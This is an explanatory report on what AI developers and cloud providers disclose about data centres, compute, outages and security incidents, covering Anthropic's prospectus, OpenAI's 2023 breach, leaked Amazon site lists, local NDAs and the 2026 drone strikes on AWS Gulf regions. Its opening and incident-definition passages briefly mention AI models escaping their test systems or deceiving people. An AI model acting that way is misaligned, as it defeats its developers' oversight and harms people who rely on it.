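# What AI developers and cloud providers must disclose about their infrastructure and incidents

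## Who runs AI and cloud infrastructure, and what a disclosure duty is

A disclosure duty is an obligation to tell someone outside an organisation something that the organisation knows. For companies that build AI systems and the companies that rent them computers, this is mostly information about infrastructure and incidents. Infrastructure covers where the data centres are, who owns them, what hardware they contain and what happens to a customer's data when a data centre fails. Incidents include outages, break-ins, and cases in which an AI model causes harm or gets out of the isolated computer system where its developer tests it. Companies in both industries disclose some of this because a law or contract requires it and some by choice, but they keep much of the rest to themselves.

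The AI and cloud industries are hard to treat separately because cloud providers host AI developers' systems. A cloud provider rents out computing from data centres it owns or leases. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud are the best known. A frontier developer trains the most capable general AI models. Examples include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude.

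### Whose computers the models run on

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI chips, estimates in *Hyperscalers control most compute* that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google and Meta also train their own models, and Epoch AI presumes in *AI Chip Owners* that their AI units mostly use the parent company's machines. OpenAI and Anthropic have no such parent and rent almost all their computing power from cloud providers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. OpenAI rents chiefly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon.

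Anthropic's infrastructure became much easier to study on 26 October 2026, when the company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A company must file this prospectus before it first sells shares to the public. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) draws on the filing to describe three main cloud suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and deals for up to $120.5 billion of computing from SpaceX through 2029. Anthropic has also written software that assigns work to different suppliers' chips, partly to depend less on any one supplier. As a result, a business that buys Claude directly from Anthropic presumably has little way of telling whose data centre processed its requests.

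The cloud providers also sell AI developers' models. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reported that 47% of Anthropic's 2025 sales went through Amazon's and Google's platforms. If something breaks, a hospital that uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, for example, may have no direct contact with the company that knows the cause.

Besides ordinary renting, both developers have begun to use sites built for them. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, partners obtain the land and power and manage the data centres, and Anthropic leases the computing. Forlini puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five years. OpenAI has announced that the energy company SB Energy will build, own and operate a data centre at the Ports Pike project under a 20-year lease to OpenAI. OpenAI's *Stargate Community* also describes campuses that Microsoft builds for the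 company, and one in Milam County, Texas, that OpenAI is developing jointly with SB Energy. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* reported that in September 2026 both developers were also looking for existing facilities of only 20 to 30 megawatts. A developer can spread the work of answering users over many small sites, but training a large model takes thousands of chips working closely together.

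These arrangements matter for disclosure because ownership largely determines who knows what. A data centre's landlord knows its address, power supply and the state of its cooling, while the developer knows what its model did, and to whom. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes that the signs of a single incident may be spread across cloud providers, developers and application makers, so that no one company sees them all. Automatic monitoring does not close the gap. The paper cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitoring software, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

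### Regions and availability zones

A cloud customer normally picks a region rather than renting a particular building. A region is a geographic area in which the provider groups its data centres and sells its services. Each region contains several availability zones. AWS's *Global infrastructure* defines a zone as one or more separate data centres with redundant power, networking and connectivity. Redundancy means spare capacity, or copies of data, that keep a service running when a part fails.

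AWS's *Availability Zones* gives the distance between zones in a region as up to 60 miles (about 100 km). The zones are far enough apart that one fire, flood or local power failure should not disable two of them, but close enough that a computer can write every change to both with a delay of only a few milliseconds. An online shop that keeps its order records in two zones should therefore be able to keep selling when one of them loses power.

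Customers are partly responsible for protecting themselves against outages. AWS keeps most of what a customer sets up in the region where it was created, unless the customer arranges to copy it to another. A shop that keeps its records in two zones of one region is protected if it loses one zone, but not if it loses the whole region. The protection also depends on facts the provider holds, such as how far apart the buildings are and what equipment they share, so the customer has to take much of the promised design on trust.

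### Standing duties and incident duties

A standing duty requires an organization to publish or file information regularly, whether or not anything has gone wrong. An incident duty requires disclosure when a defined event happens. A factory meets a standing duty when it files a yearly return of its emissions, and an incident duty when it calls the regulator after a spill.

Anthropic's prospectus is close to the standing kind of disclosure. It is a single filing, which a company makes because it has decided to go public, but it begins a routine of quarterly and annual reports. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, counted at least $475 billion of future cloud purchases, and as much as $750 billion with chip leases included. Forlini's total was $542 billion to $567 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes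 to R&D* put the total at roughly $800 billion. The journalists were adding up different things, and Anthropic's filing left them room to do so. Anthropic named four families of chips without giving the share or the gigawatts of each, and it did not explain how it divides its computing between training, research and paying customers. These disclosures may be enough for an investor judging the company's spending commitments, but they are less useful to a customer worried about outages or a neighbour worried about the water supply.

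Companies also make promises that look like standing duties. Shapero, in *OpenAI rebrands data centers as ‘compute campuses,’ unveils new framework*, reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had pledged to publish information about electricity and water use, and not to rely on the non-disclosure agreements that have limited what the public knows about data-centre deals. No statute backs the pledge, and OpenAI made it for "the campuses we own and operate". Read literally, this excludes the Ports Pike site, which SB Energy will own and operate, and any campus that Microsoft keeps. OpenAI called voluntary commitments a starting point and asked lawmakers for clear rules, including public reporting on water, energy, noise and hiring.

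### The parts of a duty

Six things define a disclosure duty, and two laws that sound alike can differ on every one.

1. The trigger is the event or level of harm that sets off an incident duty. A standing duty has a calendar instead.
2. The recipient is whoever must get the information: a regulator, an affected party (a person or organisation whose systems or data the incident touched), the operator's customers, or the public.
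3. The reporting deadline is the time allowed between discovering an incident and reporting it.
4. The content is what the report must contain.
5. Confidentiality is the set of limits on what the recipient may pass on, and to whom.
6. The penalty is what the operator risks by staying silent, reporting late or reporting falsely.

Much of the dispute is about which events must be reported. Sidhu and colleagues divide existing definitions into those that require actual harm and those that also include near misses, meaning events that could have caused serious harm but did not. The European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" by actual harm, while California's "critical safety incident" also covers some deception by a model that has not yet hurt anyone. Two policy researchers they cite, Dixon and Frase, want mandatory reports of every AI incident and near miss. Their proposal has support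 from older high-risk industries, which routinely collect near misses, and from the fact that harms that look trivial individually can be serious in aggregate. But each additional report takes the operator time, and someone at the agency may have to read it. This objection seems weaker for frontier developers than for all users of AI software, if only because there are so few frontier developers.

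An operator that must report an incident within days will not yet know much, and explaining the cause properly takes longer. Under the European Commission's template, the operator therefore first states what went wrong and the likely cause, and gives the root cause in a final report. Sidhu and colleagues contrast this with the template of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, in which the reporter classifies the cause from the outset, using categories such as misuse, human error and overreliance on the system. Dates can also be unclear, since the "end" of an incident might be the day engineers fixed the system or the day people stopped suffering from it. Because the deadline is counted from discovery, an operator with poor monitoring can report an incident long after it began without missing the deadline.

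The usefulness of a disclosure depends on who receives it and whether they must keep it confidential. A regulator that receives reports from many operators can look for patterns, but if it must keep the reports secret, other operators with the same weakness may learn nothing from them. An affected party mainly needs to know quickly which of its systems or records someone has accessed or changed.

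### Why outsiders want disclosure and operators resist it

The basic argument for disclosure is that operators know far more about their systems than anyone else does. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, requested by the state's governor, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) found "systemic opacity in key areas" of the AI industry. They argue that published information helps consumers and lawmakers make better decisions and lets outsiders check developers' safety claims. Since no safety policy prevents every bad outcome, they also favour a reporting system for harms that appear once a model is in use. Victims have a more immediate interest in disclosure, because people whose passwords have leaked need to know to change them. Disclosing an incident also lets other developers check their own systems for the same fault.

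Operators have reasons not to disclose information, some of them good. A list of sites with the spare capacity at each would help an attacker choose which building to hit, and a detailed account of a break-in can help the next intruder if it is published before the repair. Operators also worry about competitors, even those they do business with. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell it computing and compete with it, may learn enough about its needs to "inform their competitive strategies". Companies building data centres must also consider the neighbours. Local opposition blocked 45 projects worth $68 billion in the United States in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. An operator's own report of a failure may also become evidence against it in a lawsuit.

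The strength of these reasons depends on who would receive the information. Fear of attackers or rivals is a strong reason not to publish, but a much weaker reason not to report confidentially to a regulator. Fear of lawsuits is the hardest reason to defend, because it weighs most against telling the people harmed, who have the greatest need to know.

### The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their latest work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. This account comes from two people who spoke anonymously to The New York Times, whose story The Star reprinted as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). Executives told employees about the breach at an all-hands meeting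 in April 2023, and Insurance Journal's *OpenAI’s Internal AI Details Stolen in 2023 Breach, NYT Reports* (2024) adds that they also informed the board. They did not tell the public, the FBI or any other law enforcement body. The Times published its story on 4 July 2024, about fifteen months after the meeting.

The executives had two reasons, by the same account. The hacker had stolen no information about customers or partners, and they saw no threat to national security, because they thought the intruder was a private person and knew of no link to another country's government. The first reason, if true, is a fair one for not warning customers. The second is weaker because it rests on the company's own view of who the hacker was, and the executives did not call the FBI, the obvious way to test that view. Some employees feared that China or another adversary could steal the technology the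 same way. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a manager working on the safety of future systems, wrote to the board that OpenAI was doing too little to prevent that. OpenAI later dismissed him. He called the dismissal politically motivated; the company denied that his security concerns had led to it and disputed many of his claims.

Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, gave some support to the executives' estimate of the stakes when she told the Times in June 2024 that theft of her company's latest technology would "probably not" do great harm to society. But she was judging the models of the day, and other developers might still have gained from knowing how the intruder got in.

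On the reported facts, OpenAI probably broke no disclosure law. US state breach-notification laws apply when personal information is stolen, such as a name together with a Social Security number, and the Times's sources described no such theft. The SEC did not adopt its rule on reporting serious cyber incidents until July 2023, and the rule applies to listed companies, which OpenAI was not. Duties written specifically for AI came later. The European Union published its AI Act on 12 July 2024, eight days after the Times's story, and California enacted its law on frontier developers in 2025. A contract might have required OpenAI to tell a partner such as Microsoft, but the Times's story does not mention one.

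California's law would probably have made no difference had it been in force. Its theft provision covers a model's weights, the learned numbers that make the model work, and applies only if death or bodily injury results. This hacker took messages, and nobody has reported an injury. A rule that included near misses might have made a difference, depending on whether the theft of design notes from a staff forum counts as an AI incident.

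## What cloud providers withhold about sites and hardware: Amazon's data-centre list

On 11 October 2018 WikiLeaks, a website that publishes leaked documents, released a 20-page internal Amazon file giving the addresses of the company's data centres as of late 2015. According to WikiLeaks' *Amazon Atlas* (2018), the file covered more than a hundred sites in fifteen cities and nine countries. A breakdown by the trade publication Data Center Dynamics adds up to 116 sites. About a third of them, 38, were in Northern Virginia. The others were 12 in Japan, nine in China, eight each in Seattle, San Francisco and Australia, seven each in north-eastern Oregon and Dublin, six each in Singapore and Brazil, four in Germany and three in Luxembourg.

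AWS declined to comment, and nobody outside the company could confirm at the time that the file was authentic. Data Center Knowledge, another trade publication, wrote that the file, if authentic, was the most detailed information about AWS's data centres ever to become public. At that point, Amazon, Microsoft, IBM and Google published only the broad regions where they had cloud data centres, not the cities.

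A search of property records would not have produced this list, because Amazon held some sites through subsidiaries with unrevealing names, such as VaData, Inc., and rented space in many others from data-centre landlords, including Equinix and CyrusOne. In Sydney, AWS ran two of its eight sites itself and rented the other six, according to iTnews' *AWS Sydney data centre locations leaked*. At one site, the staff badges and all letters to the building manager carried the name "Vandalay Industries", a fictional company from the sitcom *Seinfeld*. Axios' *WikiLeaks outs Amazon's alleged data center locations* (2018) described that alias as an outlier.

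### What AWS, Microsoft and Google publish now

AWS has since become a little more specific. In March 2025 it began to give a geographic location for every availability zone (AWS News Feed, 2025). Rao, in *Detailed geographic information for all Amazon Web Services Regions and Availability Zones*, explained that customers in regulated industries such as finance and gambling had asked for this, and named the betting company FanDuel. Rao's example is a zone in "Virginia, United States of America". That may be enough for a betting company, since gambling laws vary by state. But Virginia is about 400 miles across, so the location will not help a customer who wants to know whether two zones are on the same flood plain.

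The table gives what each of the three largest providers now makes public. None of them publishes a list of street addresses.

| Provider | Regions and zones | Location of buildings | Number of buildings | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 39 regions, 124 zones | State or country of each zone | No total | Types, and a number for one site |
| Microsoft | Regions by name | Towns of some building projects | A total only: over 400 in 2025 | Types |
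| Google | Regions by name | Town or county of the data centres it owns | No total | Types |

Google is the most open about where its data centres are. Its *Discover where the internet lives* lists more than 50 towns, counties and larger areas, including many where the company is still building, and warns that one entry may cover several sites. Some entries are as vague as "Indiana". The list leaves out rented space, and in 2017 Data Center Knowledge noted that Google did not share the locations of the equipment it keeps in other companies' buildings to store copies of popular data. Google used to be more secretive, and eWeek's *Google's Datacenters Come to Light* described how it once took out building permits under company names such as Lapis LLC and Tetra LLC. Google gives no total number of data centres, but Virellan's *How Many Data Centers Does Google Have Around the World?* cites an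 outside estimate of about 130 large campuses.

Microsoft gives a total number of data centres, which its chief executive, Satya Nadella, put at more than 400 in July 2025, and names individual projects on its blog for local communities. In 2014, when it was about to open its first Australian cloud region in a rented building, it would not name the building in public. The Register's *Is your cloud server in the same bit barn* reported that Microsoft would, unusually, identify the site to a customer who signed a non-disclosure agreement, for instance one thinking of putting its own backup systems there. Such a customer needs to know because a single fire could destroy both its live systems and its backup. AWS did not answer the same question directly, replying that customers who followed its recommended designs would be fine in almost any circumstances. The Register objected, reasonably, that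 AWS controls its own machines in a rented building but has much less control over the landlord's power and cooling.

Independent auditors inspect the physical security of AWS's data centres, and AWS makes their reports available to customers. One report gives further detail on the general location of the sites. This is a sensible compromise for a bank that needs proof of physical security, but it is less useful to a customer worried that two of its suppliers are in the same building, since the auditors have no reason to check that.

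### Non-disclosure agreements with local governments

A new data centre needs land, planning permission and a power supply, so local officials usually learn of it well before anyone else. Developers therefore ask them to sign non-disclosure agreements (NDAs). In *Nondisclosure Agreements Are Routine. Why Are They Controversial for Data Centers?*, Saxena (2026) writes that developers usually approach a town's economic development office while still comparing sites, that officials then sign, and that residents may hear of the project only after the developer and the town have agreed the deal, including tax breaks.

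Researchers found NDAs in 25 of the 31 Virginia localities with an existing, approved or proposed data centre, according to Tom's Hardware's *Many talks between data center developers and local governments*. WLRN's *NDAs are hiding data center deals, drawing ire from locals* (2026) reported from public records that at least five state senators, the parish assessor and every member of the board that negotiated the deal signed NDAs for a $3.6 billion project in Rapides Parish, Louisiana. The contracts used the code names "Project Lightning" and "Project Pixel".

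Some of these non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) keep information even from officials. Annie Harala, a county commissioner in Minnesota, signed one without knowing that the project was Google's, and said she regretted it, according to FOX 9's *'It was really a breach of trust'*. In South Bend, Indiana, where Amazon has invested more than $13 billion, elected officials said that local government employees could not answer questions about the project because they had signed NDAs, according to Infobae's *Amazon dejará de usar acuerdos de confidencialidad con gobiernos locales* (2026). In Tucson, Arizona, the public learned that AWS was behind "Project Blue" only when somebody sent a journalist the wrong document in response to a records request. The city council then voted unanimously to drop the project, according to Boondoggle's *The Secret Cost of Data Centers*.

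The best argument for the agreements is that they keep land prices down. A developer often has to buy several neighbouring plots, and owners who know that the buyer is Google can hold out for more. A representative of the Minnesota Chamber of Commerce said in FOX 9's *Minnesota data centers* that the extra cost can stop projects that would have brought jobs and taxes. Louisiana's economic development secretary, Susan Bourgeois, told reporters that without NDAs "our work, frankly, just doesn't happen". But West Feliciana Parish, in the same state, got its data centre without one. The argument about land prices also no longer applies once the developer has bought the land, and it cannot justify withholding information about tax breaks or water supply while the council is still deciding whether to approve the project.

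Lawmakers in more than a dozen states have introduced bills to stop state agencies and local governments from signing non-disclosure agreements (NDAs), but by 21 August 2026 only Delaware's had passed the legislature, according to Miller (2026), *US lawmakers push for AI data center transparency with limited success*. Wisconsin's bill, which failed in March 2026 according to BillTrack50, would have barred local governments from approving any data centre whose developer had broken the ban. It exempted agreements that solely protect trade secrets. A North Dakota proposal would make a company that signs an NDA with an agency ineligible for that agency's permits and zoning changes. The state's governor, Kelly Armstrong, told News From The States that its public-records law already rules out such agreements and that the debate is about enforcement. In Minnesota, a ban passed a House committee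 in March, and in August Pennsylvania's governor barred the agencies he oversees from signing NDAs on data-centre projects.

Companies have moved faster than legislatures to limit NDAs, though on terms they set themselves. In *Putting communities first*, published in March 2026, Microsoft said it would stop signing NDAs with local governments and terminate existing ones worldwide. Microsoft will still use them when it buys land from private owners, GeekWire reported, and it had recently helped defeat a Washington state bill that would have required data centres to disclose more. Amazon followed on 2 October, a day after Jamie Raskin, a senior House Democrat, wrote to it and three other companies asking for copies of their agreements. Its pledge also covers public utilities, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon promises more local funding and less secrecy around data centers*, but it does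 not cancel existing agreements. Where Amazon joins a project that another developer started, it promises only to try to keep that developer's NDA from limiting what Amazon or the government can say. NDAs signed with contractors may be a larger gap. In Wharton County, Texas, the official who promised silence about an Amazon project had signed with a consulting firm, VisionFirst Advisors.

### AI chips and the 2024 reporting proposal

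Cloud providers have to name the types of chip they rent out, because customers choose between them, but they rarely say how many they have. One exception is Project Rainier, the Indiana site that Amazon built for Anthropic. Briefly's *Amazon's cloud boss says the company feels 'quite good'* put the number of Amazon's own Trainium 2 chips there at over 500,000, a figure Amazon had good reason to advertise.

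The US government came close to collecting such numbers routinely. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI. It directed the Commerce Department to make companies report any very large computing cluster that they acquired, developed or possessed, including its location and total computing power. In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to carry this out. A company would have had to notify the bureau, every quarter, if it had done either of two things or planned to do so within six months:

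- train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations;
- acquire or build a cluster with internal connections faster than 300 gigabits per second and a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second.

The bureau would then have sent questions, with 30 days to answer. An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of the time, peaks at about 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic and twice that in 8-bit, so the cluster threshold was equivalent to roughly 50,000 to 100,000 of these chips. A cluster at the threshold would complete 10^26 operations in about 12 days at its theoretical peak. Real training runs fall well short of the peak and would take longer.

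For a rented site such as Project Rainier, the two triggers would presumably have fallen on different companies, with Amazon reporting the machines and Anthropic the training run. The reports would have gone to the government, not the public, and the Defense Production Act, the 1950 law the bureau relied on, lets companies ask for confidential treatment. Commercial secrecy was therefore a weak objection. Critics, including Republican lawmakers, made the stronger objection that Congress wrote the act to secure military supplies, not to collect routine reports from software companies. The dispute became moot when President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, before the bureau had made the rule final, and the proposal lapsed.

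### Estimating capacity from outside

Without such reports, outsiders find sites through building permits, applications for grid connections and local news, and then buy satellite pictures of them. Nearly all the electricity that enters a data centre leaves it as heat, so the number and size of the cooling units around the building indicate roughly how much power it uses. Dividing that figure by the power each chip needs gives an estimate of the number of chips. Epoch AI uses this approach for its public database of very large data centres.

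Permits can make the first steps of an estimate easy. In November 2026 Walla Walla County, in Washington state, posted documents for an AWS campus of three buildings of 220,000 square feet each. Baxtel, a company that tracks data centres, listed the campus at 300 megawatts. An H100 chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 300 megawatts could supply roughly 210,000 of them. But a different chip would change the answer a good deal, and Amazon may fill the buildings with ordinary servers that train no models, so the estimate is better read as a ceiling.

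A second leak suggests that outside trackers undercount Amazon's sites. SourceMaterial's *Amazon's hidden data centres* (2025) reports that Amazon used 924 data centres in more than 50 countries in 2023, according to internal figures that SourceMaterial and Bloomberg obtained. Outside estimates had ranged from 100 to 475. *Amazon Data Center Count Surges Past 900 Sites*, Transport Topics' reprint of Bloomberg's story, gives the totals of two professional trackers as 449 and 364. In Germany, one public directory listed four Amazon sites, while the leaked data listed 50. Public statements pointed to a total closer to the leaked figure. In late 2023 Adam Selipsky, then head of AWS, said that Amazon had three times as many data centres as its nearest competitor. Microsoft was advertising 300, which would put Amazon at about 900 if Microsoft was that competitor.

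The trackers mostly missed rented space. More than 440 of Amazon's sites were in colocation facilities, where a landlord rents space to several companies under leases that are generally private. These sites supplied only about a fifth of Amazon's computing power, so a tracker could miss half the buildings and still find most of the capacity. The counts are therefore a poor guide to how well the satellite method works for the huge campuses where developers train AI models.

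Estimating how much computing went into a particular model is harder still, because outsiders cannot see what share of a developer's chips went to training. Anthropic did not explain this even in its prospectus. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that public estimates of the computing used to train Claude models have typically been too high. He also disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations. Outsiders cannot check this, but Kaplan is in a position to know, and it exposes a weakness in any rule that relies on the size of a training run. For example, the 2024 proposal's first trigger would have missed most of those models, though its cluster trigger would still have applied to large enough machines, whatever Anthropic trained on them.

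### What an attacker gains from an address

AWS says it keeps its data-centre locations "strictly confidential to maintain the security and privacy of customer data", and elsewhere tells customers that only employees and contractors with an approved need to be on site learn them. Transport Topics adds a commercial reason, which is to keep operational details from competitors. Google publishes the towns where its data centres are, but refuses public tours for security reasons.

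The privacy part of AWS's reason is hard to follow. A street address is almost useless for stealing data over the internet, and anyone who turns up in person meets guards, cameras and badges that require a second proof of identity. A Data Center Dynamics column, written when AWS opened its Canadian and British regions, called the secrecy "bogus" because anyone hostile could easily find the buildings. Some AWS sites are labelled on Google Maps, according to *Mapping out Amazon’s invisible server empire*. The column also said the secrecy caused trouble for honest customers, one of whom could not get a software licence because the supplier wanted the address where the program would run.

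Physical attack is the more serious worry. In April 2021 the FBI arrested Seth Pendley, a Texan who intended to blow up an AWS data centre in Virginia. Prosecutors said he had drawn a map of the site with routes in and out. AWS's policy had not kept him from choosing a building, and an informant and an undercover FBI employee stopped him. An attacker who can send drones, like those that hit Amazon's data centres in the Gulf in 2026, can presumably also get satellite pictures.

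Secrecy does hide rented rooms in shared buildings, which look the same from the street and in satellite images whoever the tenant is. Two professional data-centre trackers missed hundreds of them. But the secrecy that protects customers could also have led Microsoft's 2014 customer to put its backup next to its live systems without knowing it. Providers can resolve most of this conflict by privately naming the building to a customer with a specific reason to ask, as Microsoft offered to do.

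Providers have a stronger case for withholding the details that accompany an address. According to TechSpot's *Wikileaks dumps Amazon data center locations for all to see*, the 2015 file included the names, phone numbers and email addresses of contacts at many sites, the rules for accepting deliveries, and notes on which locations had no staff. An intruder could use those details to pose as a courier or pick an unstaffed building. Someone hoping to disable a whole region would want to know which buildings make up each zone and what power supply they share. Google's list of towns reveals none of this, and AWS could publish a similar list.

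## The 2026 drone strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centres and what customers knew about redundancy

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and Iran began retaliating against Gulf states that host American bases. At about 16:30 local time the next day, a drone hit an AWS data centre in the United Arab Emirates and set it on fire. Firefighters cut the power, including the generators, and one of the three availability zones in AWS's Emirates region went down. The next morning a second Emirates zone failed, at almost the same time as a zone in AWS's Bahrain region. AWS (2026) later confirmed on its public service dashboard that drones had hit two of its Emirates sites directly and that another strike near a site in Bahrain had damaged it.

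Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* dates all three strikes to 1 March, which fits AWS's log if the dates are in American time. The outages disrupted several large banks in the Emirates, two payment firms and Careem, a ride-hailing and delivery app. According to the Uptime Institute, which studies data-centre reliability, the strikes were the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of Amazon's size.

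A second Bahrain zone failed in April and took the whole region offline. By the autumn, AWS had not restored either the Bahrain or the Emirates region. On 15 September, AWS told customers it could not recover data held only in Bahrain, or only in the Emirates zone that the first drone hit.

### Iran's reasons for hitting the Bahrain site

Iran's Fars News Agency wrote on Telegram that the country had deliberately targeted the Bahrain site to identify the role of such centres in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work (Kahn, 2026, *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*). The Revolutionary Guard, the Iranian force behind the strikes, said the reason was that AWS hosts US military work there. AWS declined to comment.

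The US military uses AWS, and Kahn notes that it does so partly to run Anthropic's Claude for intelligence work. Nobody has shown that any of this work ran in Bahrain. Sean Gorman, an Air Force contractor, told the trade publication DefenseScoop that the more sensitive military work stays in facilities in the United States, though contractors' data may have been at the struck sites.

Iran's explanation also changed. TechTarget's *Middle East AWS attack highlights data center vulnerabilities* mentions Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Amazon and Google supply cloud services to the Israeli government and military. In April the Guard called Amazon an "espionage" firm and described a further strike as retaliation for the assassination of Iranians, according to Xinhua's *Iran says it hit Amazon's cloud computing center in Bahrain* (2026).

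All of these reasons concern Amazon's work for governments. If they were the Guard's real reasons, a bank or pharmacy renting machines in Bahrain was at risk because of another customer it had no way of knowing about. The case for secrecy is very strong here, since no military will let its cloud provider announce where its work runs. Customers can still infer that a provider with large military contracts may become a target in a war.

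### How redundancy across zones works

Suppose a pharmacy chain in Dubai keeps its prescription records in a database spread across all three of Amazon's zones in the Emirates. Many such databases work roughly as follows.

1. A pharmacist enters a prescription, and the database writes it in one zone.
2. The database immediately sends copies to the other two zones, which are close enough for this to take only a few milliseconds.
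3. It confirms the entry once a majority of the zones, two out of three, have stored it.
4. If one zone stops answering, the other two still form a majority and carry on.

The majority rule exists because a zone that loses contact with the others cannot detect whether they have failed or only the cable between them has. If both sides kept running separately, they might accept contradictory records. Under the rule, a single surviving zone stops accepting entries even if its machines are working.

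Storage services often cut a file into pieces, compute some extra pieces from them, and spread the whole set over three zones so that the pieces in any two can rebuild the file. This takes about one and a half times the file's size, compared with three times for three full copies, but a single zone cannot rebuild the file. AWS did not explain in its notices how S3, its main storage service, divides files, but what happened fits this pattern. Two days after the first strike, customers could save new files to S3 and read them back, while reading many older files still depended on repairs to the damaged buildings.

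The protection depends on zones failing independently. Suppose each zone is down 0.1% of the time, or about nine hours a year. If failures are independent, two of the three zones will be down at once about 3 × 0.001² of the time, which is three in a million, or roughly a minute and a half a year. But an attacker who has just hit one zone is quite likely to try another, so the calculation is almost useless for estimating a customer's risk in a war.

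### What AWS publishes about its zones

AWS's list of the shared disasters it designs against covers failures of mains power, water supply and fibre connections, as well as earthquakes, fires, tornadoes and floods, but it does not include attacks. AWS also says that zones do not share generators or cooling equipment, that it designs them to draw on independent substations, and that it updates their software at different times.

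AWS's documents are less clear about the distance between availability zones. *Regions and Availability Zones* says zones are "a meaningful distance, many kilometers" apart, and all within 100 km of each other. An AWS security guide, *Achieve redundancy using multiple Availability Zones*, instead puts 100 km between zones and concludes that disasters rarely spread from one to the next. A customer who read only the guide would have mistaken the maximum distance for the usual one.

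AWS does not publish the actual distance between any two zones, or how many buildings each contains beyond "one or more". The number of buildings matters because other data centres in the same zone can normally take over from one that fails, as Mike Chapple, who teaches information technology at the University of Notre Dame, told AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry's vulnerability to physical disasters*. In the Emirates, direct hits on two buildings disabled two zones. Either those zones had very few buildings, or the others could not take over from the one that was hit.

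AWS also withholds most details of how its services depend on one another. Customers can ask a sales representative for "insight on service interdependency" under a non-disclosure agreement. The strikes exposed some of these dependencies. On the evening of 1 March, with two zones still healthy, customers had trouble moving the public internet addresses of their failed machines to working ones, and AWS did not fully fix this until about 06:00 the next morning. Some types of machine were also hard to rent, because so many customers wanted replacements in the same two zones. When the second zone failed, nobody could start a new machine anywhere in the region, including in the zone that no drone had hit.

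### What a customer lost in one zone, three zones and two regions

The table shows what would have happened to the pharmacy chain's records in each of the two regions under three arrangements, assuming the chain moved nothing after the first strike.

| Where the chain kept its records | Emirates region | Bahrain region |
|---|---|---|
| One zone | Lost for good in the zone hit first; in the other two, AWS was still working on recovery in September | Lost for good |
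| Three zones of one region | Available until 2 March, then only partly; AWS was still working on recovery in September | Available until April, then lost for good |
| Three zones, with a copy in Europe | Safe, apart from the latest changes | Safe, apart from the latest changes |

Whether a chain using only one zone stayed online at first depended on luck. A chain in the zone AWS labels mec1-az2 was offline from the first strike, while a neighbour in mec1-az1 kept running through the first days. The chain in mec1-az2 could still recover if it had made a snapshot, a copy of a disk that AWS stores for the whole region, and used it before the next morning, when starting new machines became impossible.

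The chain with three zones came through the first strike with little trouble, as AWS had promised. On 2 March it would have run into the majority rule, and errors in S3 and in DynamoDB, AWS's main database service, would also have disrupted its application. By September AWS had neither declared the chain's data lost nor restored it. In Bahrain, the same arrangement survived the loss of one zone in March, and the chain had about a month to leave before the second failure destroyed everything.

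A copy in another region survives because it is far away, but it usually runs slightly behind. Making every prescription wait while data is copied over thousands of kilometres would be too slow, so a pharmacy chain switching to the distant copy would have to re-enter any records that had not yet arrived. The choice of second region also matters. A chain that had used Bahrain as its backup for the Emirates would have found both regions damaged by the morning of 2 March, though Bahrain would have kept working long enough for the chain to move elsewhere.

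### What AWS told customers, and when

AWS's public dashboard shows the wording and time of each notice. The times below are Emirates time.

| Time | Notice |
|---|---|
| 1 March, 16:51 | AWS is investigating problems in the Emirates region |
| 1 March, 17:19 | One zone has a "localized power issue"; customers should use the others |
| 1 March, 21:41 | "Objects" struck the data centre and caused a fire; customers running across several zones are not affected |
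| 2 March, 09:56 | One Bahrain zone has errors, which AWS later puts down to a power issue |
| 2 March, 10:46 | A second Emirates zone has a "localized power issue"; customers who can should switch to another region |
| 2 March, 14:53 | S3 can withstand the loss of one zone, and two are down |
| 3 March, 04:19 | Drones caused the damage in both countries; customers should back up their data and consider moving out of the Middle East |
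| 3 March, 20:14 | Further updates will go directly to affected customers |
| 30 April | Restoration will take several months in both regions; AWS has suspended the relevant billing |
| 15 September | Data held only in one Emirates zone, or only in Bahrain, is beyond recovery |

Amazon gave its first notice within an hour of the strike, but The Stack, a technology news site, counted nearly 36 hours between the first report of trouble and Amazon's first mention of drones. Amazon declined to answer The Stack's questions outside its dashboard. *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai* reports that Amazon also sent 404 Media a link to the dashboard when the outlet asked whether an attack had caused the outage.

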